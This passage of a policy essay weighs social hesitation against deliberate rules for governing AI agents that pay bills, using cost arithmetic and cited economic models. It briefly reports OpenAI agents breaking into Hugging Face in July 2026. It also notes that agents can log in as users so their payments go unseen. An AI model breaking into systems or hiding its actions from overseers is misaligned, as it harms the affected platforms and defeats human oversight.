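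People who start delegating despite disapproval are also unlikely to be typical. Some are careless, and their accidents could put others off. Narayanan and Kapoor point to nuclear power, where fear of local accidents caused a backlash in many countries that is widely thought to have held the technology back. But early users can also be unusually skilled, and the most experienced users of Claude Code interrupted it more often than beginners did. No study has compared the accident rates of early and late users of agents, so it's unclear whether early users' carelessness or skill has the larger effect.

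### Who uses the extra time

Delay helps when somebody uses the time to work on the problem. It helped with automatic lifts, which engineers were improving while people already rode them in houses, but hardly at all with Sedasys, which hospitals barely used. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model to let a dangerous technology become safe at some rate while society develops laws and technical fixes. The rate is lower when more people already use the technology, because large-scale harm is harder to contain. They cite the safety policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as a sign that leading developers commonly want to buy time.

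Social hesitation, however, is unplanned, so nobody knows how long it will last, and nobody is responsible for using the delay to make agents safer. Suppliers also learn little about safety from it. If a firm refuses to buy an agent because the agent keeps no proper log, the supplier learns what to build. If the firm's staff avoid the same agent because they fear looking lazy, the supplier learns only that sales are poor, and may respond by making the agent's work harder to distinguish from the user's own.

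A firm could use the delay to add precautions. Suppose the furniture maker waits a year and meanwhile adds a rule that the agent may pay only into accounts the firm has checked by telephone, which halves the harm from failures. Together, the delay and the rule cut total harm by 63%. If the firm adopted the rule on the first day instead of waiting, it would cut harm by 50% and keep the year's savings. Most of the reduction therefore does not require a delay.

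Governments may not use the time either, because they often act only after something has gone wrong. Regulators introduced new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too fast, after the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have played a part. *Radical Optionality* warns that uncertainty about AI tempts people to delay action and that delay is also risky. If agents spread slowly and cause few visible accidents, officials may see no reason to act, and have no rules ready when use picks up.

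### Use that moves out of sight

Some workers already hide their use of AI to avoid being penalized for it, and secret delegation is likely to be more dangerous than open delegation. When a worker uses an agent secretly, nobody else reads its log and the firm sets no limit on its spending. The supplier may never hear about a fault, because the worker would have to admit to using the agent to report it.

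A small amount of hiding can cancel the benefit of disapproval. Suppose disapproval cuts the number of delegated tasks from 100 to 86, in line with the 14% fall in Almog's experiment, and a task delegated secretly does twice the harm of one delegated openly. If workers hide 14 of the 86 tasks, the total harm is the same as from 100 open ones. If a secret task does three times the harm, hiding seven is enough.

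An agent's payments are harder to hide than its drafts, because an official payment agent needs its own access to the bank account, which somebody has to grant. This is a reason to expect less hiding in the tasks that matter most. But an agent that operates a user's web browser could log in as that user, and the bank would record the payment as the user's own.

Hesitation may affect learning more than it affects accidents. If a hundred firms each pay 20 bills a week through agents, a firm with no misdirected payments in three months can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about one in 87. If all hundred firms pool their records and none has misdirected a payment, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about one in 8,700. Firms whose staff delegate secretly have no records to contribute.

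### When the norm gives way

If people delegate only once enough others do, delegation can jump when it passes a threshold, and a jump after a long delay would involve much more capable agents than an early one. At the pace METR reports, two more years would multiply the length of the tasks that AI can complete by about 100. Firms that had never let an agent pay a bill might start with agents that can run the whole accounts department.

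Rapid adoption is dangerous because faults take time to notice. Suppose a country has a million firms that each pay 20 bills a week, and an agent sends one payment in 10,000 to the wrong account. Nobody notices for three months. If 1% of firms use the agent during that time, it misdirects 260 payments, and at €4,800 each the losses are about €1.2 million. If the share climbs steadily from zero to half of all firms over the three months, it misdirects 6,500 payments, and the losses are about €31 million.

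Two years of steady improvement at 30% a year would reduce the 6,500 to about 3,600, still almost 14 times as many as in the slow case. But a fault that affects thousands of firms should be noticed sooner. If customers complained at once and banks stopped the agent as soon as 50 had done so, a rush would do no more damage than slow growth. The rush does more damage because suppliers wait a month to chase a late payment, so complaints come late.

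The national figures show no sudden jump in adoption so far, and if the norm weakens in one profession at a time, the risk would be spread over several years. Hesitation makes a rush possible without making it likely, but a planner who relied on hesitation for safety would have no control over whether adoption came gradually or in a rush.

### People whom office norms don't reach

A bookkeeper who avoids agents for fear of looking lazy has no effect on the companies that build them or the criminals who use them. The AI Futures Project expects the most important early users of advanced AI to be AI developers, governments and the armed forces. Developers already use their newest models at work, and few regulations prevent this. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* uses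 the incident to examine Europe's reporting rules.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor concede that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process by which organisations adopt AI. Their argument that AI spreads slowly therefore doesn't cover deliberate misuse. Their assessment of misuse instead depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and on how well society can absorb an attack.

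Hesitation could make that balance worse. If criminals use agents to search for weak points in hospital and school computers, while the staff who maintain them avoid agents because their colleagues disapprove, the norm slows only the defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan count schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the places that are badly defended now, and want public money to go into AI tools that find their flaws before criminals do.

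A firm's norms can prevent ordinary mistakes, such as an agent paying the wrong supplier, because the harm starts with the firm's own choice to use the agent. So hesitation may reduce accidents from everyday delegation while doing nothing about attacks or what happens inside AI companies.

### How hesitation compares with rules

The social penalty acts as a kind of tax on delegation. Acemoglu and Lensman show that firms adopt a risky technology too early because they ignore the harm to others, and that a tax equal to that expected harm would correct this. The right tax is higher where the harm to others is larger and where firms would find it harder to stop using the technology. It also changes over time, eventually falling to zero if people learn fast enough.

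The social penalty is rarely the right size. Suppose the furniture maker's agent misdirects a payment one Friday in 200, and each mistake takes up 20 hours of its suppliers' time in total. The right penalty is then six minutes a week. If the bookkeeper would give up 20 minutes a week to avoid disapproval, the penalty is more than three times too high. For an accountant whose equally rare mistakes would each take up 200 hours of clients' time, the right penalty is an hour a week, so the same 20 minutes is only a third of what it should be. A uniform penalty also can't correct the order in which industries adopt if those that would do the most harm to others have the least to lose themselves.

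Governments and firms have more deliberate ways to slow down or supervise delegation.

| | What determines how much it restrains a task | How well it follows the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Social hesitation | What colleagues can see and dislike | Poorly |
| Staged rollout | Limits that rise as evidence accumulates | Well, if the limits depend on the possible damage |
| Licensing | The list of uses that need approval | Well between categories, less well within them |
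| Incident reporting | It doesn't restrain tasks directly | It shows where the risks are |
| Liability | What the firm would have to pay | Well, if victims can prove the cause |

A staged rollout provides most of the benefits of hesitation without relying on embarrassment. The furniture maker could let the agent pay bills under €500 from known suppliers for three months, check every payment, and raise the limit to €5,000 only if nothing has gone wrong. This is a small version of Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit. The payment limit responds to results, whereas colleagues' disapproval may persist after a hundred thousand correct payments, or fade despite a fault that nobody has heard about.

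Acemoglu and Lensman propose something similar for whole industries, which they call a regulatory sandbox. Industries that could do little harm may use the new technology freely, while the riskiest have to wait until a set date. They prove that, under the assumptions of their model, some version of this policy is always better than no regulation. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, also prefers small experiments to a pause, to find harms while it is still possible to limit them. Somebody has to decide which industries are risky, though, and competition gives firms a reason to move to the next stage early.

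Licensing suits products that a regulator can examine before sale. Lawfare offers aviation as a model. The US Federal Aviation Administration approves each new type of aircraft, and other rules cover who may fly it and how airlines maintain it. If a licensing requirement covers the right uses, it blocks dangerous ones directly, which hesitation can't do. But it can also keep a useful product from people who would have been safe with it, as some of Sedasys's supporters would say.

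Kapoor and Narayanan oppose licences for AI models themselves in an essay replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who doubts in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that AI is normal enough for ordinary policy. They think a licence would burden companies that have done no harm, and would have to cover more and more models because freely downloadable ones are only months behind the best. Their objection has less force against licences for particular uses, such as letting an agent move other people's money. There they worry more that the categories will be too crude. For example, a rule that treats all of insurance as high-risk would slow down harmless uses of AI, such as reading scanned forms, as much as harmful ones, such as rejecting claims.

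Incident reporting speeds up learning instead of slowing down use. In Gans's terms, it lets society learn more from each firm that adopts, so fewer firms need to take the risk. Reporting duties are still weak. The Institute for Law & AI finds important limits in the European Union's duties and cites two other events as signs that incidents can go unreported. One, in May 2026, involved RubyGems, a library of shared software, and the other was a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, relies on news reports, as Narayanan and Kapoor note, so it would miss an error like a misdirected €4,800.

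Liability comes closest to the ideal tax, because it makes a firm pay for the harm it causes others. A firm that would have to compensate clients for lost payments has a reason to delegate small bills first and check the large ones, even if no rule requires it. Liability fails when victims can't prove what caused the loss or the firm can't pay. It can also discourage useful products. Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo in which patents on medical implants fell by 35% after it seemed that courts might extend liability.

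Clear rules about what is allowed can also reduce hesitation. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how the American drone industry grew quickly after regulators set clear requirements in 2016, with more registered drones and certified pilots. If a bookkeeper's profession published a standard for payment agents that required a spending limit and a weekly check of the log, she could delegate and her colleagues would still consider her careful. Such a standard would replace the norm against delegating with one about how to delegate.
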